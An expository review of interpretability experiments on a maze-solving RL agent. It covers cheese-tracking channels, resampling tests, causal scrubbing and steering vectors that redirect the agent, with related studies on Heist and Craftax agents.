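Comparing paired inputs avoids the problem of a classifier that computes the feature itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers make two inputs that differ in one feature, run the network on both, and subtract one set of activations from the other. For example, if two activations are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, the difference is (1, 1). Activations that don't change carry no information about whether the cheese is present in that maze, while those that change depend on its presence somehow but may not affect the mouse's move.

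Mini and colleagues already knew that the location of the cheese helped predict whether the mouse would go to it, so whatever drew the mouse to the cheese had to depend on activations that changed when the cheese was removed. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse on its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations halfway through the network. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, which suggested that this part of the network was a useful place to look.

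The difference still consisted of 32,768 numbers. Turner had built a tool that displayed the activations and updated them whenever someone edited the maze, and Peli used it to look through the channels that the cheese affected. In one of them, channel 55, the numbers on the 16×16 grid were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and when the cheese moved left, the positive numbers did too. Peli then set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse's tendency to go to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

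The team then looked through the other channels while moving the cheese around, and found that eleven of the 128 visibly followed it: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. These cheese-tracking channels give the network several representations of the cheese's position at this layer, so disabling one leaves ten others.

Trim and Grayston inspected earlier layers by eye and found no channel that responded only to the cheese. Channels in the first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. Further on, some responded near the mouse, with a peak slightly below its position. Trim and Grayston suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese because its position in training was so predictable, or that a cheese detector might appear only in deeper layers. The eleven channels are evidence for the second explanation.

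### Choosing channels by eye

Some of the 128 channels could appear to track the cheese by chance. Suppose each channel's largest activation fell on a random square of the 16×16 grid, and any peak within one square of the cheese counted as a match. In a single maze, about 128 × 9/256, or 4.5, channels would match by chance. If the cheese then moved to two more positions and the peak had to match each time, the expected number would drop to 128 × (9/256)³, or about 0.006. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain eleven channels that follow the cheese around the maze.

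Selection bias is more of a concern. Strong patterns are easier to see than faint ones, and channels with strong activations may affect the network's output more, whatever they represent. If editing the channels researchers picked has a larger effect than editing random ones, the difference might only reflect the picked channels' stronger activations. Mini and colleagues raise this possibility and give an example. When they replaced channel 55's activations with those from a maze with cheese somewhere else, the action probabilities changed by an average of 0.31 percent. The same replacement in channel 52, which they had picked at random, changed them by 0.06 percent. Channel 55 still had the larger effect when the other maze had cheese in the same place and the information about the cheese therefore stayed the same, at 0.18 percent compared with 0.06 percent for channel 52.

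Picking channels by eye also misses any representation that doesn't look like a map of the maze, such as one spread over many channels. The network may therefore encode the cheese's position outside the eleven channels found this way. A stricter search would score all 128 channels on how closely they track the cheese's position, using a threshold chosen in advance, and confirm the selected channels on new mazes. It would also repeat the search on a network with random weights, because some channels of an untrained network might track the cheese too, given that the cheese has a distinctive colour and convolutions preserve position.

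### Directions in the last convolutional layer

The mouse needs more than the cheese's location to choose which way to turn. Another researcher used the team's tools to look for information about the direction in the last convolutional layer, with a different pair of mazes. These differed in the position of one wall, which changed the first move towards the cheese from up to right. Channel 121 changed a lot. Its activations summed to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up, and to about 10 or less in rotated versions where it led another way.

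The pattern held across random mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where a total above 30 almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high total was a much less reliable sign of the cheese's direction, but the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time.

Channel 73 did the same for moving right. At decision squares where its total exceeded 30, the results were as follows:

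| Position of the cheese | Path to the cheese leads right | Path to the corner leads right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right 5×5 region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

In both kinds of maze, a high total appears to make the final layers favour going right. That direction leads to the cheese in mazes like those in training, but more often to the top-right corner in other mazes. Part of the contrast may be due to distance, because decision squares in the first group are usually closer to both destinations, and the analysis did not control for this.

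An experiment with channel 121 suggests that these channels influence the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, the mouse found the cheese 40 percent of the time normally and 52 percent of the time with channel 121 set to zero. But no single channel determines the mouse's route. In one maze, setting sixteen seemingly important channels to zero changed many of the arrows, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese.

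Together with the eleven channels, these results suggest that the failure lies less in detecting the cheese than in how the later layers turn the positions of the cheese, walls and mouse into a direction. Halfway through, the network still detects cheese that is far from the corner, but by the last convolutional layer the direction channels often favour the corner instead.

### When several goals share the same channels

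The search for cheese channels worked partly because the maze has only one object to reach. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network trained on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue key, a green key, a red key and then a gem, in that order. The study used paired inputs in a T-shaped maze, with the same agent path but a different object at the end, and recorded each channel's average activation at every step.

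The first of the network's five convolutional layers had channels that detected a single kind of object, including five for blue keys. The study found no such specialization in the last two layers, where the same channels responded to all four objects at different levels. Over a run, a channel's average activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the fourth layer and 0.931 in the fifth. A linear probe on the fourth layer still identified the current target with 99.3 percent accuracy.

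The channels might have been mixing distinct features that a better method could separate. To check, the study trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features also responded to several objects at different strengths. In these layers, the target's identity seems to be encoded in how strongly shared channels respond. A probe can read this, but it is easy to miss when looking at one picture at a time.

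## Testing whether those activations drive the choice

Eleven channels halfway through the maze network track the cheese's location, but the mouse's choice may not depend on them. Later layers multiply each channel by weights, and if those weights are near zero or their effects cancel out, a channel can track the cheese perfectly without affecting the mouse's moves.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case of this in a network trained to count the objects in a picture. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each patch of the picture, plus a summary from which it produces its answer. They ran the network on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object erased, then copied the activations for the remaining object from the first run into the second. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear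 probes could barely read the count from those activations. In the last layers probes read the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by then the network has stopped passing information from the patches to the summary.

Even when a network uses some information, a probe may read it differently from the network. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes recovered a variable accurately along directions that had little to do with how the network used it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes a more direct test by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. They found that a probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to that behaviour.

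### Zeroing, clamping and resampling

Researchers test whether an activation affects the network's choice by changing the activation and letting the network finish its forward pass. Depending on the claim they are testing, they can set the activation to zero, clamp it to another fixed value, or replace it with its value on another input (resampling).

Suppose an activation is always either 4 or 6, and later layers work properly as long as it is near 5. The network doesn't use the difference between 4 and 6, but setting the activation to 0 could still wreck the output, because later layers have never received a 0 there. Clamping it to its average of 5 is less disruptive, but the activation never takes that value either. Resampling gives a 4 or a 6, so the output stays the same, as it should.

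How much this matters in the maze network depends on the channel. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* zeroed channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, which was reasonable because that channel is often close to zero. But channel 7 in the same layer (not the cheese-tracking channel with that number) ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero makes little sense. Channel 55 is an intermediate case. It is normally about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, so zeroing it removes the peak but also raises the rest of the grid.

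Zeroing a single channel can also miss an effect when several channels carry the same information. If three channels each add 5 to the score for turning towards the cheese, and the mouse turns whenever the total exceeds 4, zeroing one channel leaves 10 and the mouse still turns. If there is no cheese and the total is 0, copying in one channel from a maze with cheese is enough to make the mouse turn. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this mismatch. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured it in image classifiers, where removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. The weak effect of zeroing channel 55 is therefore poor evidence about the cheese-tracking channels as a group.

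Resampling keeps each replaced value realistic, but the resulting combination of values may be unrealistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. In the maze network, resampling can leave eleven channels with the cheese on the left while other channels still carry traces of cheese on the right, a state that no picture of a maze would produce.

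Such a state may be harmless if later layers ignore the mismatch, but it could also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test input. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only because they had activated one of these pathways. Simple measures of how far the edited activations lay from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. Checking for out-of-range neurons can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its range, so the problem may be more common.

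### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned resampling into a general test of explanations. A hypothesis specifies which input features each part of the network depends on. If a part depends only on feature F, replacing its activations with those from any other input with the same F should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing makes every swap the hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

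For example, Redwood Research studied a small language-model-style network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that some components check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. On a scale where 100 percent is the normal network's performance and 0 percent is its performance when its outputs are shuffled relative to the correct answers, two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88 and 84 percent. The complete version, which was more specific and so allowed more swaps, scored 72 percent, so it was roughly right but left something out.

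The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it sometimes passes a hypothesis that omits something important. One of its developers later wrote that it had mainly contributed negative results, by showing that popular explanations were less complete than people thought, but still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers.

### Swapping the cheese channels between mazes

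Mini and colleagues applied a simple form of this test to the maze network. Their hypothesis divides the computation into two routes from picture to action:

- picture → position of the cheese → 11 cheese-tracking channels → action
- picture → anything else, possibly including the cheese → 117 other channels → action

If this is right, the eleven channels would be the same in any two mazes with cheese at the same place in the picture, whatever the walls look like. The test runs as follows:

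1. Take a maze, and generate a second one at random with cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on the second maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Put the mouse on an open square of the first maze and run the network up to the layer that contains these channels.
4. Overwrite the eleven channels with the stored activations and leave the other 117 alone.
5. Finish the forward pass and record the action probabilities.
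6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every open square, and compare the probabilities with the originals.

The comparison repeats the same steps with the cheese elsewhere in the second maze. The hypothesis predicts no change when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the second maze has it in a different place, the mouse should act more as if its own maze had cheese there.

The test cannot completely isolate the cheese's position. Cheese always sits on an open square, so two mazes with cheese in the same place also both have an open square there and are both large enough to include it. A channel that partly encoded these facts would also pass the test.

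The results in individual mazes look much as predicted. In one maze, resampling from the same cheese position changed the action probabilities by 0.2 percent on average, compared with 1.3 percent for a different position. When the resampled activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to the corresponding place in its own maze. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner. The direction of these changes is better evidence than their size, because almost any large disturbance could change the mouse's moves, but few would send it to a chosen place.

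Mini and colleagues also counted how often resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square in a larger set of 200 mazes. For 30 mazes, they averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares, and repeated this with eleven randomly selected channels as a control.

| Measure | Channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable action changed at the decision square | 11 cheese-tracking | 11% | 40% |
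| Average change in action probabilities | 11 cheese-tracking | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities | 11 random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese in the second maze made the effect almost four times as large by the first measure, from about 22 mazes out of 200 to about 80, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The effect grew by less than half by the second measure. It did not grow at all for the random channels, as expected of channels that do not carry the cheese's position.

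### Why the two measures disagree

The average uses total-variation distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all the actions a. Suppose the network gives up, right, down, left and staying put the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and resampling changes them to 0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Two of the probabilities have changed by 0.20 each, so the distance is ½ × 0.40 = 0.20. In other words, a fifth of the probability has moved from one action to another. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets have no action in common.

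Mini and colleagues also call their statistic the average absolute difference between action probabilities. Taken literally, that would give 0.40/5 = 0.08 in this example instead of 0.20. The four percentages can still be compared with each other, because they share one scale under either definition.

Averaging the distance over squares can hide a large change at the one square that matters. Imagine a maze with 100 open squares, where the network goes towards the cheese at the decision square with probability 0.60 and towards the corner with probability 0.40. Resampling changes these to 0.10 and 0.90 and leaves the other 99 squares alone. The distance at the decision square is 0.50 and the mouse will probably end up somewhere else, but the average over the maze is only 0.005. An edit that shifts 0.005 of probability on every square has the same average, yet the mouse behaves almost exactly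 as before.

This dilution is hard to avoid because the mazes have no loops. In such a maze, the first step towards one place differs from the first step towards another only on squares along the path between them. From any side corridor off that path, the way out is the same whether the mouse is heading for the old cheese position or the new one. Even perfect redirection would therefore leave the best move unchanged on most squares of a large maze.

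Counting changes in the most probable action has the opposite weakness, because a tiny shift can count as much as a complete change of direction. If the network is split 51 to 49 between two actions, a shift of two percentage points reverses their order. Some of the 40 percent and some of the 11 percent may be near-ties of this kind. Reporting the total-variation distance at the decision square would avoid both problems.

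A reader of the March 2023 post proposed weighting squares by the share of time the mouse would spend on each in the long run. This would reduce the influence of squares the mouse never visits. But a mouse that reaches the top-right region and settles there would spend nearly all its time on one or two squares, which would dominate the average. Weighting each square by the probability that the mouse visits it at least once seems better.

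### The disturbance that should not be there

One result fits the hypothesis badly. Under the hypothesis, resampling with the cheese in the same place should leave the eleven channels unchanged, unlike random channels. But resampling the eleven changed the action probabilities by 0.88 percent, more than the 0.60 percent for random channels.

Mini and colleagues said the numbers were somewhat weaker than they would have expected if the hypothesis were true. They attributed this to the selection bias that the comparison of channels 55 and 52 suggested.

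A bias towards influential channels could explain why the figure is higher than for the random channels, but not why it is above zero. If a channel depended only on the cheese's position, its activations would be identical in both mazes, and overwriting them would have no effect however influential the channel was. The strict hypothesis is therefore false, and the eleven channels also carry other information, perhaps about nearby walls or the mouse, that affects the network's output. It is still unclear how much of their normal effect comes from the cheese.

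The resampling method may also have made the comparison less clear. The paper describes generating new mazes separately for each channel, while the post describes using a single second maze for all eleven. If the resampling was done as the paper describes, moving the cheese would have given the network up to eleven conflicting cheese positions at once. Their effects might partly cancel out, in which case the 1.26 percent would understate the effect of changing the position consistently across channels.

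A better control would use channels as influential as the eleven. One could measure influence separately by adding random noise of a fixed size to each channel and recording how much the action probabilities change. One could then draw many sets of eleven equally influential channels from the other 117 and resample them with the cheese in the same place. If these sets also changed the probabilities by 0.88 percent or more, influence would be enough to explain the awkward result. A clearly larger change would also support the idea that the cheese-tracking channels carry less unrelated information than others. If the change stayed near 0.60 percent, influence would not explain the result.

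Kousar and Zia use another control, which scrambles the content of a disturbance but keeps its size. Whenever they replaced a block's output with its average, they also tried adding the same change with its channels shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision image classifier, the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage as the real ones, so the damage was little evidence of what the blocks had computed. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. The same control in the maze network would be to shuffle the changes among the eleven channels and check whether the mouse still went to the new cheese position. Since all eleven carry that position, a shuffle might leave some of the signal intact, so randomly flipping the sign of each change would be a useful second control.

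### A procedure for such a test

1. Write down which feature the activations are supposed to carry, and what the network should do if one changes that feature alone.
2. Choose the activations on one set of mazes and test them on another.
3. Replace the activations with their own values from the same forward pass. The output must not change. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) ran this check on 320 galaxies, and the predictions were exactly the same.
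4. Resample all the chosen activations together, from several mazes that share the feature and several that do not. Use one source maze at a time.
5. At the decision square, record the total-variation distance, whether the most probable action changed, and whether the new action leads where the hypothesis predicts.
6. Repeat the test with many control sets that match the chosen activations in influence, and report the whole spread of results.

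## Redirecting the network by editing its activations

When Mini and colleagues copied the cheese-tracking channels from one maze into another, every activation came from a real maze. Setting the activations by hand is a stronger test. If these channels mark where the cheese is, and the mouse's moves depend on that mark, then marking an empty square should draw the mouse there.

### One activation out of 32,768

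Channel 55 is a 16×16 grid that covers the 25×25 squares of the maze. To send the mouse to a particular square, Mini and colleagues found the matching position in the grid, set that single activation to +5.5, and let the network finish its forward pass. They did this at every step and changed nothing else.

The mouse often walked to the marked area and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets towards the upper right. In one maze it worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. A team member guessed that in the largest mazes, marking about eleven activations would draw the mouse to the top-left corner roughly 50 percent of the time and to the bottom right 14 percent of the time. The unedited network also tends to ignore real cheese far from the top right, so an artificial mark seems to fail in much the same places as real cheese.

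The value of 5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. The team tuned it by hand in one maze, and chose a large value because large values worked better. A large value may be necessary because the other ten cheese-tracking channels still indicate no cheese at the target. The edit therefore shows that later layers respond to channel 55, but not that channel 55 could redirect the mouse at normal strength.

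Mini and colleagues also replaced the whole channel with a uniform −0.2, its usual background value, plus a peak at the target. The mouse went to the target about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, probably because this edit erased the cheese's peak. The peak seems to matter more than the pattern of negative values around it. This fits the architecture, since the next block begins with a ReLU and only the residual connection can carry negative values past it.

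However, the eleven channels do not all have the same effect. Marking a square in channel 88 had a similar effect to marking it in channel 55, but marking a square in channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner.

### Normalized path probability

To compare edits, the team needed a measure of how strongly the network heads for a given square. The probability of walking straight there is the product of the action probabilities along the shortest path, but this product shrinks with every step and so makes distant squares look hopeless. Mini and colleagues instead used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of those action probabilities:

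P_path = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose the correct path to a square takes three moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, and the score is its cube root, 0.71. A path of any length with a probability of 0.71 at every step would get the same score.

They removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. This small difference compounds with each step. At a constant probability per step, the mouse has a 1.3 percent chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away with 0.647, and a 2.6 percent chance with 0.695. The chance of eventually reaching the target is higher in both cases, since a mouse that pauses or takes a wrong step can still recover.

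The measure can also be high when the network fails at the decision square. Suppose a path has twenty steps, and the network gives the correct move a probability of 0.95 on nineteen of them but only 0.05 at the decision square. The mouse will almost always take the wrong turning, yet the path scores 0.82. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of control. Comparing scores for the same square with and without the edit is more informative.

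Mini and colleagues made this comparison with a set of seven channels they considered the most effective. On average, the edit raised the score at every distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. But the score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it, then levelled off near 0.2, which is what a mouse would score by choosing among its five actions at random.

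Average scores were lower in larger mazes, although the team had thought from individual examples that the mouse was harder to steer in small ones. Both may be true, since most squares in a small maze are close to the mouse's usual route, so scores can be high even if the edit does little.

### Real cheese works better

The team also targeted each square by putting real cheese on it, without editing the network. This raised the scores more than any of their edits. They concluded that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese besides the eleven channels.

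That is likely, given that they picked the channels by eye, but the comparison does not establish it. Real cheese produces a patch of activations with a different shape and strength in each channel, whereas the edit writes the same number at one position in all eleven, so some of the gap could come from the crudeness of the imitation. Copying all eleven channels from a maze with real cheese at the target and computing the same scores would test this. If real cheese still worked better, the remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

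### The cheese vector

Another kind of edit changes the whole layer at once and doesn't require anyone to know what the individual channels do. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations to change behaviour without retraining. The team's "cheese vector" for a maze is the difference that had led them to channel 55, between the activations with and without cheese when the mouse is on its starting square s₀:

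v = a(cheese, s₀) − a(no cheese, s₀).

Here a stands for all 32,768 activations at the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels. Then, wherever the mouse was in that maze, they replaced the activations a with

a′ = a + αv.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Suppose a layer has two activations and the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the activations are (0, 0) when the mouse reaches another square, subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the later layers use these new values.

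Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to turning towards the top right. The probability of turning towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

To test whether any disturbance to the network would have the same effect, the team added random numbers of similar size to the same layer. The arrows became short and disordered, whereas the mouse still navigated competently with the cheese vector subtracted. This rules out a general effect of disturbance, but the control is not a close match. The cheese can affect only nearby activations, so the cheese vector is zero over much of the grid. Adding random numbers only where the cheese vector is nonzero would be a fairer comparison.

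A vector from one maze also made the mouse ignore the cheese in another maze that had different walls but the cheese in the same place. It often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares from that position in each direction, but it had no effect in a maze where the cheese was farther away. The vector therefore seems to carry information about cheese at a particular place rather than a general interest in cheese.

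Turner later tried the method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had predicted, with 80 percent confidence, that it would clearly work on at least seven of the fourteen. It worked on all of them except the n = 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese. The result for the n = 2 network was ambiguous, however, because that network rarely seeks cheese.

### When subtraction amounts to hiding the cheese

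On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the network would have without cheese:

a(cheese, s₀) − [a(cheese, s₀) − a(no cheese, s₀)] = a(no cheese, s₀).

The team pointed out that this need not hold once the mouse moves, because they computed the vector with the mouse at the start. One reader was less surprised that the method worked. The reader argued that subtracting the cheese from the input picture would remove it, and that the same should be roughly true in later layers while the network is still decoding the picture. The layer where the method stops working might then be where the network begins to work out its moves.

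The architecture supports the reader's argument more than the team's discussion suggests. At this layer, an object in the middle of the picture can affect at most a 10×10 patch of each 16×16 grid, and an object in a corner can affect only a 5×5 patch. The cheese vector can be wrong only at positions that both the cheese and the mouse can affect, with the mouse at either its starting square or its current one. If both mouse squares are more than about 16 maze squares from the cheese, horizontally or vertically, the patches cannot overlap, so subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese. At shorter distances, the effects may differ.

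Mini and colleagues compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the picture. The network behaved the same in both conditions in the mazes generated from seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze from seed 7. This may be because that maze is only 5×5 squares, so the mouse is always near the cheese, where one would expect the subtraction to be inexact. Three mazes are too few to confirm this explanation. A better test would plot the difference between the two conditions against the distance from mouse to cheese over many mazes.

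### The top-right vector

The team also looked for a vector that would change the other main tendency, going to the top right. Peli had noticed that this tendency was stronger when the highest reachable square on the right was closer to the actual corner of the picture. Turner therefore opened a corridor to that corner in a copy of the maze, ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start, and subtracted:

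t = a(maze with corridor, s₀) − a(original maze, s₀).

Turner's account and the appendix of the team's paper both give the two mazes in the order shown here. The formula in the body of the paper reverses that order, which would swap adding and subtracting, and also removes the cheese from one of the mazes.

In the original maze from seed 0, the mouse headed up and to the right but settled in a dead end below the top-right corner. When Turner added the vector t, the mouse went all the way to the corner. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector increased the probability of turning towards the top right at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and one small maze showed no effect.

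Turner also varied the strength of the edit in the seed 0 maze. Half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector had a strong one, while five or ten times the vector had little further effect. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to move down or left, and its behaviour no longer made sense. Surprisingly, the network tolerated ten times the vector, even though training never exposed its later layers to such activations.

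The vector from seed 0 also drew the mouse to the corner in another large maze. In a third, it produced more of a tendency to go up and then right. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. That would make sense if the vector marks a place in the picture, because a small maze is surrounded by padding, which puts its corner near the middle of the picture. A general drive towards the top right should instead have sent the mouse to the larger maze's corner.

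The two edits can be combined. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had expected that the vectors might interfere. But when the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors change largely separate parts of the grid, so they have little opportunity to interfere at this layer.

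### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector had a large effect, but adding it did almost nothing. Adding the top-right vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

The team first thought the cheese vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it didn't, so they dropped the idea. Peli suggested instead that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at a particular location. On this view, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it makes the cheese more noticeable to a network that has already detected it.

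Adding the vector did not help even in those of the 100 mazes where the mouse usually went to the corner. The lack of improvement therefore can't be due only to the mouse usually going to the cheese anyway. In the mazes where it went to the corner, the network presumably detected the cheese but gave it little weight in later layers, as the direction channels in the last convolutional layer also suggest.

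Peli's idea may also explain the top-right vector, which Turner made by opening a corridor that most mazes don't have. Adding the vector would then give the network signs of a corridor that isn't there, while subtracting it would have no effect because there are no such signs to remove. On this account, each vector represents a feature at a particular place, and an edit works when it adds a missing feature or removes a present one. The paper instead suggests that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, which the vector increases. This does not explain why subtracting the vector fails to reduce the priority.

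The shared explanation makes predictions that would be easy to test. Adding a cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to where the cheese used to be. The edits to channel 55, which add a mark to an empty square, partly support this prediction. Subtracting the top-right vector should also have an effect in mazes where a corridor already reaches the corner of the picture.

### Is channel 55 a motivation or a belief?

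In the comments on the March 2023 post, a reader suggested that channel 55 might encode only a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" covered all the computation that draws the mouse to a target, down to its simplest operations. By that definition, editing channel 55 changes part of the motivation. Peli also defended the team's wording, on the grounds that different cheese-tracking channels seemed to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

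The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations but saw a practical difference between editing an agent's beliefs and editing its values. Suppose someone wants an intelligent agent to put red balls in a blue basket. If the agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to find a false belief that would make it do this. Editing its values might be more reliable, if a separate part of the agent contains them. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give this kind of control over more capable agents, and said he was mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured.

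Much of this disagreement is about words, but the competing interpretations also predict different effects from the edits. If an edit changes where the network represents cheese as being, the mouse should respond to the marked location as it would to real cheese, which it sometimes ignores. If an edit changes how strongly the network pursues cheese, the effect should not depend on where the cheese is, and edits should be able to strengthen the pursuit as well as weaken it.

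The results mostly favour the belief interpretation. The mouse ignores some artificial marks, especially in places where it would also tend to ignore cheese. The cheese vector works only near the position for which the team computed it, and adding it does not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. In seeds 0 and 12, subtracting it has the same effect as hiding the cheese. In seed 7, the effects do not match exactly, but this gives little support to the motivation interpretation, since a vector computed with the mouse elsewhere could easily fail to hide the cheese well in such a small maze.

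Channel 42 is better evidence for Peli's view. If all eleven channels were copies of one record of the cheese's position, marking a square in any of them should have similar effects, but it doesn't. So some channels may contribute to pursuing cheese only in certain areas. But nobody has found an activation in this network that sets how much the mouse pursues cheese wherever the cheese is. Channel 55 is part of a motivation in Turner's broad sense, but the experiments have shown only that changing it changes the target.

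### Keys, arms and reflexes

Later experiments tried similar edits on agents with several possible targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes one such experiment on the network that plays Heist, the game with three keys and a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. A cruder edit, adding one constant to every activation in a layer, was much more effective at changing this than steering vectors of the kind used in the cheese maze. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer made the agent choose the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 percent of the time.

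The likely reason is that activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant may therefore make the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key. Finding the right constants also took trial and error.

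Setting activations to zero over part of the maze gave a clearer result. In this layer, strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has not yet visited. Setting them to zero over three of the four arms made the agent go to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. The agent also avoided the zeroed arms after the objects had changed places. Like the edits in the cheese maze, this edit therefore controls where the agent goes rather than which object it prefers.

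This result is stronger evidence than the study's edits at single positions because zero is within the normal range of these activations. Most of the successful single-position edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may have worked through a mechanism the network does not normally use. The same concern applies to setting channel 55 to 5.5. The Heist results come mostly from one trained network at one point in its training.

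*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a failed attempt to redirect a transformer agent with about 5 million weights in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict its next achievement or the next item it would gather, but probes on the raw observation did about as well. Using the directions found by the probes as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

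Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original to earn about as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. This method needs extra training for every new goal. The study interprets the result as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals rather than redirecting a general planner.

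### When the contrast is zero

The cheese vector comes from comparing the network's activations on two different pictures. Other steering methods compare activations from runs that ended differently, and these methods can fail in a network without memory. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) demonstrate this in *Policy Gradient Steering* with a small network that can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes part, the network receives the same observation whichever way it then goes, so its activations are identical and subtracting them gives zero. Averaging over the whole run gives a nonzero vector, but that vector reflects the squares the agent visits after it has chosen a route. Adding it barely changed the probability of taking the upper route, which was 0.41 with steering and 0.43 without.

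The same would happen in the cheese maze if researchers compared runs that ended at the cheese with runs that ended in the corner of the same maze. At the decision square, the activations would be the same in both sets of runs.

Poupart and colleagues get around the problem by looking at actions. For each action the agent took, they compute how a small change in the activations would change the log-probability of that action. They then average these gradients, weighted by how well the rest of the run satisfied the new preference:

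v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(action | observation).

G is the later reward under the new preference and b is a baseline that reduces noise. The two routes begin with different actions, so their gradients differ even though their activations are the same. Adding this vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 that Poupart and colleagues obtained by retraining the weights. The paths became only slightly longer.

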